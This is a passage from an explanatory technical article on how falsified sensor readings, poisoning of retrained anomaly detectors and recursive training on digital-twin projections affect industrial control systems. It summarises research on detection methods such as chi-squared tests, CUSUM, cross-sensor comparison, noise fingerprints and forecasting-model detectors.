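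The proofs assume an attacker who knows how the vehicle moves and can replace the images digitally. They cover any detector that receives the network's position estimates and the other sensors' readings, but not one that also examines the images. In the simulations, the researchers shifted the pixels of real-time images or considered substituting recorded ones. With a real camera, shifting an image could leave gaps at its edges or make nearby and distant objects move by the wrong amounts. A detector that had the original image might notice these faults.

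### When physics, other sensors or a larger model would help

Physical laws limit which readings are possible, so checking against them exposes crude fabrications. For example, a tank that loses a tenth of its excess temperature at each step cannot stay 20 degrees above its surroundings with the heater off. If a genuine power meter shows that the heating element is drawing no current, that steady reading must be wrong. But a twin can also simulate the power meter. Because its builders have included the relevant laws, the false temperature and the false current will be consistent with each other.

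A second sensor can expose a false reading, but not if an attacker falsifies both sensors so that they agree. Suppose the tank has cooled to 2 degrees above its surroundings after the heater burned out. If one probe correctly reads 2.0 and an attacker makes the other read 20.0, the two-probe autoencoder returns 11.0 for both. Each error is 9, so the score rises from about 0.01 to 81. If the attacker instead makes the probes read 20.1 and 19.9, the autoencoder returns 20.0 for both and the score is 0.01 again.

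Erba and Tippenhauer found the same pattern in their most resistant detector. Its recall was 0.96 when they replayed readings from one of its three sensors, 0.77 when they replayed two, and 0.00 when they replayed all three. Detectors that also monitored unaltered signals likewise detected the lane-change attack more easily.

Genuine sensors help only if the detector uses them well. The rule-based detector received all 43 variables from the simulated water network and was supposed to check the relationships among them. Replaying four of them lowered its recall from 0.47 to 0.01, although the other 39 were still genuine.

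Even when every sensor reading in a plant is false, contrary evidence may exist elsewhere. Erba and Tippenhauer give the example of an attacker who replays old footage from a street camera. The attacker cannot change the weather or daylight, which other people can observe. A model can use this evidence only if someone adds it to the input.

A larger model might detect the false data if the fabrication has a flaw that smaller models miss, such as the reduced sensor noise in the lane-change attack. But the detector that rejected the flat line had only six input values, so its success did not come from size. If a false stream has the same distribution as genuine data across everything the model receives, no model of any size can tell the two apart better than chance.

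## What happens when false readings become training data

Readings that a detector accepts usually stay in the historian, and engineers may train the next version of the model on them. A false reading can therefore influence decisions long after the false stream has stopped. Corrupting a model through its training data is called *poisoning*. Poisoning is usually deliberate, but simulated values stored by accident can do similar damage.

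### Drift and slow falsification

Equipment ages, seasons change and operators adjust settings, so normal readings shift over time. Engineers call this *drift* and retrain models to keep up with it. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study of two recordings from one industrial testbed. The readings had drifted so much between recordings that a detector trained on the older one was useless until the researchers retrained it.

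Gradually falsified readings can look exactly like drift. Suppose limescale builds up on the tank's heating element until it supplies 0.1 degrees less warming per step than the controller requests. The tank settles at 19 degrees above its surroundings instead of 20, and its residuals average −0.1. Now suppose the heater works properly, but someone gradually lowers the reported temperature until it is 1 degree too low. The readings again settle at 19, and the residuals again average −0.1.

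This match is exact at every step. If s[k] is the amount by which the reported temperature is too low, the readings are the same as those from an honest probe in a tank that loses d[k] degrees of warming, where

d[k] = s[k+1] − 0.9·s[k]

A detector that receives only the readings and the heater commands cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but an engineer could by inspecting the element or using another thermometer. Without such a check, retraining treats both cases as drift.

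### Moving a baseline without an alarm

The simplest retrained model is a running average, or baseline, that the program updates after every reading:

new baseline = 0.99 × old baseline + 0.01 × reading

Suppose the detector accepts any reading within 3 standard deviations of the baseline, and every false reading is 2 standard deviations above it. Each false reading passes and raises the baseline by 0.02 standard deviations. After 500 readings, the baseline has moved by 10 standard deviations without triggering an alarm. At one reading a minute, the tank's baseline would rise from 20 degrees to about 43 in a little over eight hours. A genuine reading of 20 would then trigger the alarm.

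These false readings rise too smoothly to be realistic. If they had the tank's usual scatter, about 16 per cent would cross the limit. If they averaged only 0.2 standard deviations above the baseline, the alarm rate would be 0.33 per cent, close to the normal 0.27, but producing the same shift would take about 5,000 readings, or three and a half days.

The detector also ignores the heater. At 43 degrees with a heater setting of 2, residuals from the tank's equation average 2.3, which would quickly expose the false readings if the equation stayed fixed. But if engineers re-estimated the equation from those readings, they might conclude that the coefficient had risen from 0.90 to about 0.95.

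Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate how fast such an attack can shift a detector's average. Their detector, designed for computer network traffic, measures how far new data lie from the average of past data. If it keeps a fixed number of readings, n, then i false readings can move the average by i/n times the acceptance limit. A weight of 0.01 corresponds to n = 100, so the fastest attack needs about 333 false readings to move the tank's baseline by 10 standard deviations.

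A detector that keeps all past data is harder to move. If it starts with n readings, i false readings can shift it by at most ln(1 + i/n) times the limit. With 100 genuine readings at the start, the same attack needs at least 2,700 false ones. However, this detector also adapts more and more slowly to genuine drift, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

Mixing in genuine readings gives better protection. If a fraction ν of the incoming data is false, the average shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times the limit. With 5 per cent false data, the shift is at most 0.16 standard deviations. A shift of 10 standard deviations would require 77 per cent false data. This bound assumes that the genuine readings stay centred on the original baseline and that the detector continues to accept them. There is no protection if all the data come from one probe and an attacker replaces every reading.

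### Poisoning industrial detectors

Kravchik and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison an autoencoder that detects false readings and that engineers periodically retrain on new plant data. The attacker controls one sensor and eventually wants to report, for example, a low water level while a tank overflows. The detector would normally flag this, so the attacker first sends milder false readings for it to train on. These must not trigger an alarm, because the retraining program discards any data that do. The retrained detector must also still accept normal data.

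The researchers compared two methods. One moved the false readings in steps from the normal pattern towards the planned attack. The other calculated how each change to the training data would alter the retrained network. They tested both on recordings from three water systems, using different attacks and networks that examined 2 to 30 consecutive readings at a time.

| Dataset | Stepwise method: successful settings | False sequences needed | Calculated method: successful settings | False sequences needed |
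|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 25 of 28 | 1–39 | 20 of 28 | 1–21 |
| BATADAL | 4 of 4 | 1–8 | 3 of 4 | 1–40 |
| WADI | 3 of 4 | 1–3 | 4 of 4 | 18–135 |

The attack is harder than the counts may suggest, because each sequence is a long series of readings covering at least one full cycle of the signal. In tests on artificial sine waves, one sequence contained 1,000 readings and the original training set had only ten sequences. Many of those attacks needed several times as much false data as there was original training data. Kravchik and colleagues point out that a human operator might notice such a long campaign, or that normal drift might undo its effect.

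The attacker also had considerable advantages. The detectors monitored only three or four signals from each water system, so few genuine readings could conflict with the false one. The attacker knew the network's design and settings. When the researchers used false data designed for the autoencoder to poison a different type of network, the final attack was detectable in all 70 settings they tried. The poisoning reduced the second network's errors by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack.

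The researchers also attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Its controllers responded to the false readings by opening and closing valves, which changed other signals and could shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. An accurate twin could supply both predictions.

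With these models, all four attacks on the simulated plant succeeded after 4 to 11 false sequences. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none in three of the attacks and 71 in the fourth, all just before the plant shut down. The difficulty of predicting the plant's behaviour is still a significant obstacle. The researchers conclude that tests on recorded data alone are not enough to judge the threat.

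They tried three defences. First, they lowered the alarm threshold, which made many attacks fail or require more false data. On SWaT, they could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Second, they had the network examine longer runs of readings. This slightly reduced its *F1 score*, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The score fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for runs of 40.

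The third defence was to run two detectors together, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22. For the larger of two test attacks, poisoning the detectors separately took 8 and 5 false sequences, but poisoning both at once took 62. The combination made the attack much slower but did not prevent it, and the researchers tested it only on artificial data.

### Mislabelled attacks and hidden triggers

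Poisoning can be much simpler if attack readings enter the "normal" training set directly, whether through an attacker or a careless data export. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 detectors on SWaT. The researchers added attack readings equal to between 1 and 10 per cent of the normal training data, and set each detector's threshold using separate, correctly labelled data.

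| Detector | What it measures | F1 score, clean data | Largest fall in F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in reproducing 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Error in reproducing one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from the main linear patterns in the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
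| Isolation forest | How easily random divisions separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | Less than 0.001 |

The sequence autoencoder had the best score on clean data, but adding 1 per cent of randomly chosen attack readings to its training data halved the score to 0.440. The same amount reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's score to 0.335. This detector accepts a reading if its training set contains a few similar ones, so a small number of mislabelled examples can make a whole attack look normal. The scores of methods that summarise the entire dataset changed far less.

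The experiment may exaggerate the damage to the nearest-neighbour detector. Ozbek and colleagues divided most of the data at random, so an attack reading in the test set could have an almost identical one, taken a second earlier or later, in the training set. A new attack would probably have fewer close matches. Adding random noise to normal training readings had little effect, but the researchers tested only one noise level.

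Poisoning can also create a *backdoor*, a hidden response that appears only when the model receives a particular pattern, or trigger. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition to find such triggers in models that forecast spacecraft data. The organisers had inserted pairs of identical patterns into the training data, so that a poisoned model would respond to the first pattern by forecasting a copy of it. They warn that such false forecasts could repeatedly put a spacecraft into safe mode. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes backdoors with a delayed effect, which researchers created by poisoning the training data at 3 per cent of time points.

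Evidence for automatic cleaning of poisoned sensor data is weaker. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) tested whether language models could find and correct poisoned readings from phones and wearable devices. The researchers gave the models only poisoned samples, so a model that labelled everything as poisoned would have scored perfectly on detection. The tests therefore could not measure how often the models would wrongly flag clean readings.

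A twin's readings could mislead a model even if they contained no attack pattern. Suppose engineers train a model to predict heater failures from temperatures and maintenance records. If a twin's simulated readings of a working heater replaced the real temperatures during 10 of 100 past failures, the model would learn that one failure in ten leaves the temperature unchanged. Each false temperature would look normal by itself, but the training data would pair it with a failing heater.

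### Recalibrating a twin on its own projections

A twin also needs recalibration as its physical counterpart changes. If its projections have entered the historian without labels, the recalibration program may treat them as measurements and fit the twin partly to its own output.

Suppose the program estimates the mean and variance of the tank's disturbances from n independent values. It assumes a normal distribution and uses *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the mean and variance that make the observed values most probable. The estimated variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean:

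estimated variance = (1/n) × the sum of (value − sample mean)²

The sample mean is the point that makes the sum of squared deviations smallest, so dividing that sum by n gives a variance estimate that is slightly too low on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. If the twin generates its next n values from this estimate, and the program fits those in turn, the expected variance shrinks by the same factor in every round. With n = 100, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the original variance remains after 100 rounds.

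A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average. In half of all runs, less than about 13 per cent of the original variance remains. Dividing the sum by n − 1 instead of n makes each estimate correct on average, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still eventually falls to zero. Random errors multiply from round to round, so the variance shrinks in a typical run and grows in a few. With this correction, half of all runs have less than about 36 per cent of the original variance after 100 rounds.

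The mean also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly wrong. After 100 rounds with the original formula, it is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from its starting point. In the tank, this error would add or subtract 0.8 degrees at each step and put the twin's settled temperature 8 degrees off.

The shrinking variance also tightens alarm limits. If the variance falls to 37 per cent, a limit set at 3 estimated standard deviations is only 1.8 degrees from the mean. Even if the mean is correct, about 7 per cent of genuine residuals would cross that limit, compared with the intended 0.27 per cent. The twin's projections would cross it no more often than intended.

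Suresh and colleagues show that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. If the program uses 1,440 values, one for each minute of the day, and recalibrates daily, the average variance takes almost four years to fall to 37 per cent. But the decline is this gradual only if the projections include random disturbances. A program that recalibrated only on gaps filled with the most likely temperatures would estimate a variance of zero after one round, because the residuals would all be zero.

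Rare events, which include many equipment failures, can disappear sooner. By the researchers' formula for data made up of separate categories, an event that occurs five times in the original record has about a 58 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds of resampling, and an event that occurs once has about a 16 per cent chance.

### What real data changes

Researchers call this kind of degradation *model collapse* and have mostly studied it in models that generate text and images. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if each new model trains only on synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when researchers kept the original real data and added synthetic data to it.

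The same calculation for the tank's disturbances shows how much this matters. Each row below starts from a model fitted to real data.

| Data used in each round | Average variance left after 100 rounds | Does the twin follow a real change in the tank? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new projections | 37% | No |
| All earlier data and 100 new projections | 99% | No |
| 90 new projections and 10 new measurements | 95% | Yes, covering 90% of a change in the mean after 22 rounds |

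Keeping the old data almost stops the variance from shrinking, because each new batch of projections is a smaller share of the total. Researchers disagree about whether this works in the long run for more complicated models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews results on both sides, including an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on a large accumulation of synthetic data can do worse than one trained only on real data.

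Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the term for errors that grow without limit. A model can avoid that and still be permanently less accurate than one trained on real data.

For a twin, the dispute matters less than the last column of the table. If the tank's insulation improves, only new measurements contain information about the improvement, not the old ones or the twin's projections. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse, so new measurements address both problems.

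Despite these results, a few projections in a twin's data will not necessarily make it collapse. Suresh and colleagues describe the distributions they studied as almost toy-like, and a twin's equations limit what recalibration can change. The new measurements must also be genuine. If an attacker supplies them, they will shift the twin towards the false readings, as they did the baseline.

### When simulated training data help

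Training on simulated data can also improve a model. Liu and David describe an object detector that performed better after training on synthetic images with varied lighting, textures and poses than after training on real images alone. In another example, researchers trained a robotic hand in simulations that varied the size, weight and friction of objects, and the skills transferred to a physical hand. This technique, *domain randomisation*, exposes a model to many versions of the simulated world, so it relies less on the errors of any one version.

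If the tank's engineers have records of only two heater failures, they could similarly use the twin to simulate thousands more, varying the starting temperature and the coefficient. These simulated readings add information because the engineers know when each simulated heater fails and have built the physics of cooling into the twin. The twin's projections add no information about the tank when they are fed back into it as if they were measurements.

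If each reading is labeled with its source, engineers can train a failure detector on simulated examples while recalibrating the digital twin only on measurements. They can also remove the simulated examples and retrain the detector if they later find an error in the twin.

Correctly labeled data can still mislead a detector if the simulation is inaccurate. If the twin simulates only sudden burnouts but real heating elements usually weaken over several weeks, a detector trained on its data may miss most real failures. Engineers therefore need to test the detector on real failures that they did not use to build the detector or the twin. The test data also need independent checks, such as comparison with a second thermometer, because a model trained on false readings could score well on a test set that contains them too.

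Engineers can guard against slow poisoning by comparing each retrained model with an old, fixed version as well as the previous one. In the baseline example, each update moved the average by 0.02 standard deviations. A rule that paused retraining once the average had moved 1 standard deviation in total would have stopped the attack after 50 readings. The rule would also pause retraining during genuine drift, so someone would have to inspect the tank before allowing the baseline to move further.

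## Detecting false data by examining the readings

An operator can often look for false data before anyone inspects the tank. Passive tests examine only the readings and do not act on the equipment. They compare each reading with a model's prediction, earlier readings, readings from other sensors or the sensor's usual noise.

| Test | False stream it catches | False stream that passes |
|---|---|---|
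| Size of a single residual | Sudden jumps, shuffled readings | A flat line, a small lasting error |
| Cumulative sum of residuals | A small lasting error | A long replay under unchanged conditions |
| Patterns over time | A short recording in a loop, a twin with a wrong coefficient | A long replay under unchanged conditions, a perfect twin |
| Comparison across sensors | One false sensor among genuine ones | Consistent false readings from every sensor |
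| The sensor's own noise | A replaced or disconnected sensor | A replay, a constant added to genuine readings |

### Testing one residual at a time

The chi-squared test squares each residual, divides it by its normal variance σ² and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold:

z[k] = r[k]²/σ²

The heated tank's residuals have a variance of 1, so the alarm rule with a limit of 3 is a chi-squared test with a threshold of 9. With several sensors, the test adjusts for the usual correlations between their residuals and adds up the squares to give z. On genuine data, the average of z equals the number of sensors. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to calculate the threshold from the false alarm rate that an operator will accept. With two sensors, a rate of 10 per cent requires a threshold of 4.60, and 1 per cent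 requires 9.21.

This test easily catches a shuffled record but misses a flat line, because it responds only to large residuals. A lower limit would fix this if it covered several readings at once, since a single residual near zero is normal. In a block of ten genuine residuals from the tank, the squares add up to 10 on average and to less than 0.5 only about once in 150,000 blocks. At one reading a second, a lower limit of 0.5 on this sum would expose a flat line within ten seconds and cause a false alarm about once every two and a half weeks.

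False alarms are the main drawback of setting a low threshold for flagging large residuals. At one reading a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 86 false alarms a day. If a plant suffers one attack a year, its staff will investigate more than 31,000 false alarms for each real one.

To cut false alarms to one a day, the operator would have to raise the limit on the tank's residual from 3.3 to 4.4. The test would then be almost useless against a probe that reads 2 degrees too high. After the first wrong reading, that error adds only 0.2 to each residual, so the next alarm would come after about 17 hours on average, compared with 24 hours for genuine data.

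### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total so that small errors in the same direction build up. For the tank, the total could be

S[k] = max(0, S[k−1] + r[k] − 0.1)

Subtracting 0.1 at each step stops ordinary disturbances from building up, and a second total tracks errors in the other direction. If the test resets after raising an alarm whenever either total passes 40, about one alarm a day is false. It detects the probe's 2-degree error in about six minutes on average, compared with 17 hours for the single-residual test.

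This version can miss a large but brief error. A single residual of 30 would usually leave the total below 40, so the operator should also keep a limit on individual residuals.

Murguia and Ruths analyse a CUSUM that adds the squared residual and subtracts a fixed amount at each step. This amount must be greater than the number of sensors, or the total will keep rising on genuine data. They then calculate the largest lasting error an attacker could cause without raising an alarm.

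If the tank has only the single-residual test, an attacker can hold every residual at 3. With a constant heater setting, the reported temperature then settles 30 degrees too high, because 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Against a CUSUM with b = 1.1, the attacker can use up the allowance once but must then hold the squared residual at 1.1, which reduces the lasting error to about 10.5 degrees.

The ratio between these errors is √(α/b), where α is the chi-squared threshold. For two sensors and false alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, Murguia and Ruths say that the chi-squared test allows at least twice as much error, but their formula gives a ratio between 1.5 and 2.1.

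The calculation assumes the attacker knows the system, the estimator and the detector perfectly. To avoid a CUSUM alarm at the start, the attacker must also know the current total, which the operator never sends over the network. Murguia and Ruths consider this a security advantage of tests with memory.

A complete absence of alarms would also be suspicious. At one reading a second, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent normally raises three or four alarms an hour, and the chance of none in three hours is about one in 50,000. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) therefore also considers "hidden" attacks, which keep the alarm rate at its normal level. These attacks can cause errors of any size unless the operator adds other tests, because each alarm counts only once, however large the residual that triggered it.

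### Judging a detector by the damage it allows

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by running it on a fixed set of attacks and comparing its detection rate with its false alarm rate. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, argue that this comparison fails if the attacker knows the detector. The attacker adjusts the false readings to stay below whatever threshold the operator chooses, so the detection rate is always zero. But a lower threshold still helps, because it forces the false readings closer to the model's predictions, which limits the harm they can do.

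Their measure consists of the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time and the average time between false alarms. They prefer this time to a percentage because a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means little unless the operator knows how often the detector makes a decision. A test with memory may also wait for more readings before deciding, so it does not make decisions at regular intervals.

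Urbina and colleagues applied the measure to a water tank in a treatment testbed. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, an attacker must therefore make the reported level at least 0.3 metres too low. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. The single-residual test prevented an overflow only when its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented an overflow while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate because the researchers measured it over eight hours of normal operation, long enough for only about three false alarms.

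More accurate models also slowed the attacker down. In another part of the testbed, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, which would damage the filtration membranes. This took more than five minutes against the most detailed of three models and less than three minutes against the other two, but none of the models could prevent it indefinitely.

Tests with memory also performed better on data from a large US water utility and in a simulated power grid. In the grid simulation, models that included the control inputs reduced the possible deviation by about a factor of ten compared with models that used only past readings. The single-residual test did better only at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of earlier studies had still used tests without memory.

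Their measure is most useful when the attacker has limited access. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant into an unsafe state, and no threshold limits the damage in that case.

### Patterns in residuals of normal size

A stream can have residuals of the right size in the wrong pattern. Suppose someone simulates the tank but makes every negative disturbance positive. The squared residuals have exactly the same distribution as in genuine data, so the chi-squared test and a CUSUM of squares both raise alarms at their usual rates. But the average residual is 0.8 instead of 0, and the reported temperature settles 8 degrees too high.

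Checking the signs of the residuals would expose a stream in which they are all positive almost immediately, because the chance of 20 positive residuals in a row is about one in a million. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes one such test, CUSIGN. It adds 1 to a total for each positive residual and subtracts 1 for each negative one, and it keeps a second total for the opposite direction.

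In the paper's example, genuine data trigger a CUSIGN alarm on about one reading in six, so a single alarm does not indicate false data. The operator checks whether the alarm rate stays between about 10 and 23 per cent. Two simulated attacks pushed CUSIGN's alarm rate outside these limits but did not change the alarm rate of an ordinary CUSUM.

Other tests compare readings from different times. The correlation test, for example, exposes a twin with a wrong coefficient. A search for exact repeats would catch a short recording played in a loop, such as the 21 seconds that Stuxnet replayed, because genuine temperatures recorded to a tenth of a degree would almost never repeat a sequence of 21 values.

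A long recording with no repeats passes all these tests if the heater setting has not changed. So does a perfect twin.

### Comparing sensors with one another

Comparing sensors can expose a false stream that looks flawless by itself. Suppose the tank has two temperature probes, each with an error variance of 0.1. Their readings normally differ by about 0.45 degrees, so an operator might set an alarm for differences above 1.34 degrees, three times that amount. If a perfect twin replaced one probe, its simulated temperature would soon drift away from the real one, and about two-thirds of its readings would trigger the alarm. But if the twin supplied both probes' readings from a single simulated temperature, the alarm rate would stay normal.

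Most plants don't have two probes for every measurement, but readings from different sensors are often related. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) train a separate model to predict each sensor's reading from all the others, and raise an alarm if any reading is too far from its prediction. This makes readings harder to falsify, because changing one also changes the predictions for other sensors and can make a genuine reading look wrong.

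An attacker who controls several sensors can still search for false values that keep every difference within its limit. Ghafouri and colleagues prove that finding the best set of values is computationally hard in general, but their approximate methods produced very effective attacks on linear models, neural networks and a combination of the two. In these tests, the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

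Ghafouri and colleagues then adjusted the alarm limits to reduce the worst damage. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the critical sensor that an attacker could falsify most and tightens its limit. It loosens the limits on sensors where an attack would do the least harm, to keep the total number of false alarms roughly constant. They report that this significantly reduced the damage with no appreciable increase in false alarms.

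Urbina and colleagues also found that, in the water utility's data, modeling two closely correlated signals together limited the damage more than modeling them separately, assuming that the attacker altered only one of the signals.

### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Two sensors of the same design have slightly different noise because of small differences in manufacturing and installation. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) used this noise as a fingerprint. They divided recordings from 44 industrial and low-cost sensors into short sections, measured properties of the noise and trained a classifier that identified the sensor correctly between 90 and 97 per cent of the time.

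This method can detect a replaced sensor, or two sensors whose connections someone has swapped. It can also detect a disconnected sensor, which sends a constant value with no noise. This is useful because in some plants, disconnecting a sensor does not raise an alarm by default. The method might also detect the lane-change attack, whose false signal lacked most of the usual sensor noise.

A replay reproduces the noise along with the readings, so Ahmed and colleagues accept that it may go undetected. A false stream may also go undetected if the attacker has learned the fingerprint and adds similar noise.

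They also argue that an attacker who modifies a reading will inevitably change its noise, but adding a constant 2 degrees to every genuine reading leaves the noise unchanged. The accuracy figures don't show how well the method would resist a twin, because identifying one of 44 known sensors is easier than rejecting an unknown source that imitates one of them.

It is also hard to separate a sensor's noise from the behaviour of the equipment. Sloshing water makes a level sensor's readings vary, so the researchers recorded the fingerprints of level sensors while the water was still.

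### Digital twins as monitors

A digital twin can supply the predictions for all the residual tests. NIST's *How Digital Twins Could Protect Manufacturers From Cyberattacks* (2023) describes an experiment with the University of Michigan on an off-the-shelf 3D printer. While the printer made a plastic hourglass, software compared the print head's measured temperature with the temperature the twin calculated.

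The software first used models trained on normal operation to detect anomalies. Other models then checked whether each anomaly matched any in a library of known problems, such as extra cooling from a fan. If it did not, the software labelled it a possible attack and left the decision to a human expert.

The researchers cooled the printer with an external fan and launched several attacks, some of which made the printer report incorrect temperatures. The system correctly distinguished the attacks from the ordinary anomalies. But because it identifies attacks by ruling out the known faults in its library, it would mistake a new kind of fault for an attack, and it could dismiss false readings that imitated a known fault as harmless. NIST says the researchers plan to test more varied and aggressive attacks.

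*Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* by Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026) describes a more elaborate twin. A neural network predicts the readings of a water plant, and its training penalises predictions that break certain physical laws, for example by showing water entering a tank without raising the level or flowing out. A second network classifies the last 50 residuals (the differences between predicted and reported readings) as normal, an attack on one part of the plant or an attack on several parts.

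| Dataset | False alarm rate, best earlier detector | False alarm rate, twin | Reduction | Average time to detection, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 5.9% | 3.3% | 44.1% | 43.7 s |
| WADI | 7.4% | 4.2% | 43.2% | 51.4 s |

The physical laws account for much of the improvement. When the researchers removed the rule about water entering and leaving tanks, the false alarm rate on SWaT doubled to 6.7 per cent.

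A false alarm rate of 3.3 per cent, or about 48 minutes a day, is still high for daily use. Homaei and colleagues reduced it to 1.1 per cent by raising the confidence required for an alarm, which delayed detection by 12.5 seconds on average. They give this as 9.5 minutes a day, but 1.1 per cent of a day is about 16 minutes. In the worst hour, when staff changed shifts and adjusted settings, the false alarm rate reached 8.7 per cent.

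The comparison with earlier detectors also gives the twin an advantage, as the researchers acknowledge. They trained its classifier to separate the types of attack, while the other detectors learned only to model the data and had a simple classifier added afterwards.

The researchers tested the twin on 36 attacks from the SWaT dataset and 15 from WADI. The testbeds' operators had carried out these attacks years earlier, so they could not have tailored them to this twin. The researchers also tested small changes to the data, calculated to mislead the system. When calculated with full knowledge of the networks, the larger changes evaded detection in 17 to 22 per cent of cases.

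The tests did not include an attacker who falsifies all the sensors consistently. Homaei and colleagues accept that such an attacker's readings could satisfy all the physical laws, but consider this highly improbable because it would require access to every controller in the plant. That is reasonable if the attacker has to alter each controller separately, but if the twin receives its readings through a single gateway or historian, controlling that one point could be enough.

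### A general forecasting model as a second detector

A twin of one plant may work poorly on another. When Homaei and colleagues trained theirs on SWaT and tested it on WADI without retraining, it raised false alarms on 18.3 per cent of normal data. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, try to avoid this problem by using a forecasting model that needs no training on the plant's own data. Google trained the model, TimesFM, on billions of data points from many fields.

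The detector first collects enough readings for TimesFM to make useful forecasts. It then measures the forecast errors during a period of normal operation and applies a chi-squared test to later errors. The detector excludes any reading that triggers an alarm from the history TimesFM uses for its next forecast, which helps keep false values out. The operator runs this detector alongside an ordinary one based on a model of the plant.

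The researchers tested two attacks on a simulation of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a power network with 14 junctions. Both detectors received 34 measurements of frequency and power flow, and the attacker could alter all of them. One attack was a replay. In the other, the attacker knew the plant and the ordinary detector perfectly, and calculated the false readings that would distort the state estimate most without noticeably raising that detector's alarm rate.

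| Attack on the 14-bus simulation | Ordinary detector | TimesFM detector |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Alarms only at the start | Alarms throughout |
| Attack designed against the ordinary detector | No alarms | Detected in all 10 trials |

These results show that a second detector can expose an attack designed to evade the first. They are weaker evidence about whether TimesFM can recognise a realistic false stream, because the replay was a loop of only 11 readings, or 0.22 seconds, and had an obvious repeating pattern. In a separate simulation of a mass on a spring, sustained alarms began after about 20 false readings, around when a 21-reading recording started to repeat. Anand and colleagues did not test a long replay or new readings from an accurate twin.

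In the main tests, the attacker also didn't know about the second detector. In one small test, the attacker could submit trial readings to it and observe the results. In the mass-and-spring simulation with a single sensor, having to avoid both detectors reduced the error the attacker could cause from 0.637 to 0.007, a factor of 91. This is encouraging, but the attacker had only 20 rounds to improve the false readings, and the test consisted of ten trials.

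TimesFM also forecasts each measurement without using the other sensors or any control commands, although the chi-squared test accounts for correlations between the forecast errors. In a real plant, a change in the heater setting could therefore look like an anomaly. The false alarm rate was already slightly high on the 14-bus system, which the researchers attribute to the short period they used to measure normal errors.

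### Replacing suspect readings with forecasts

Anand and colleagues also propose that, when the detector raises an alarm, the software replace the suspect reading with the TimesFM forecast and continue to estimate the plant's state. They tested this on the mass and spring with one sensor, which the attacker controlled. Across 20 trials, the forecasts gave a more accurate estimate than the false readings did.

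The test system was unusually easy to forecast because it had no random disturbances. The mass repeated the same back-and-forth motion indefinitely, so a few past cycles were enough to predict the next ones. The tank is less predictable. Ten steps after the last trusted reading, even the best forecast has a typical error of about 2.1 degrees, hardly better than always assuming the tank's average temperature.

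Replacing the readings that software flags as false also means that each false alarm puts a false reading into the data. With a limit of 3.3 degrees on the tank's residual, the software would replace about 86 genuine readings a day with values at least 3.3 degrees wrong. If the historian stored only the replacements, it would lose the most unusual real measurements, which may be the ones a failure-prediction model needs most.

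A real fault could cause a more serious error. If the heater burned out, the residuals would average −2, and the first alarm would come after about ten readings. If the software then used forecasts from a twin with a working heater until someone cleared the alarm, the stream would show the tank warming back towards 20 degrees while the real tank continued to cool.

Forecasts can enter the detector's history even when there is no alarm. In the mass-and-spring tests, the detector stored each accepted reading as a blend of 80 per cent measurement and 20 per cent forecast. In the 14-bus tests, it stored only the measurements.

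A forecast may be the safest value for a controller to use for a few seconds during an attack. The software should store the forecast separately from the original reading, with a label and a time limit. An operator could then recover the real measurement after a false alarm, and the training program could exclude the forecast from its data.

### What a better model is worth

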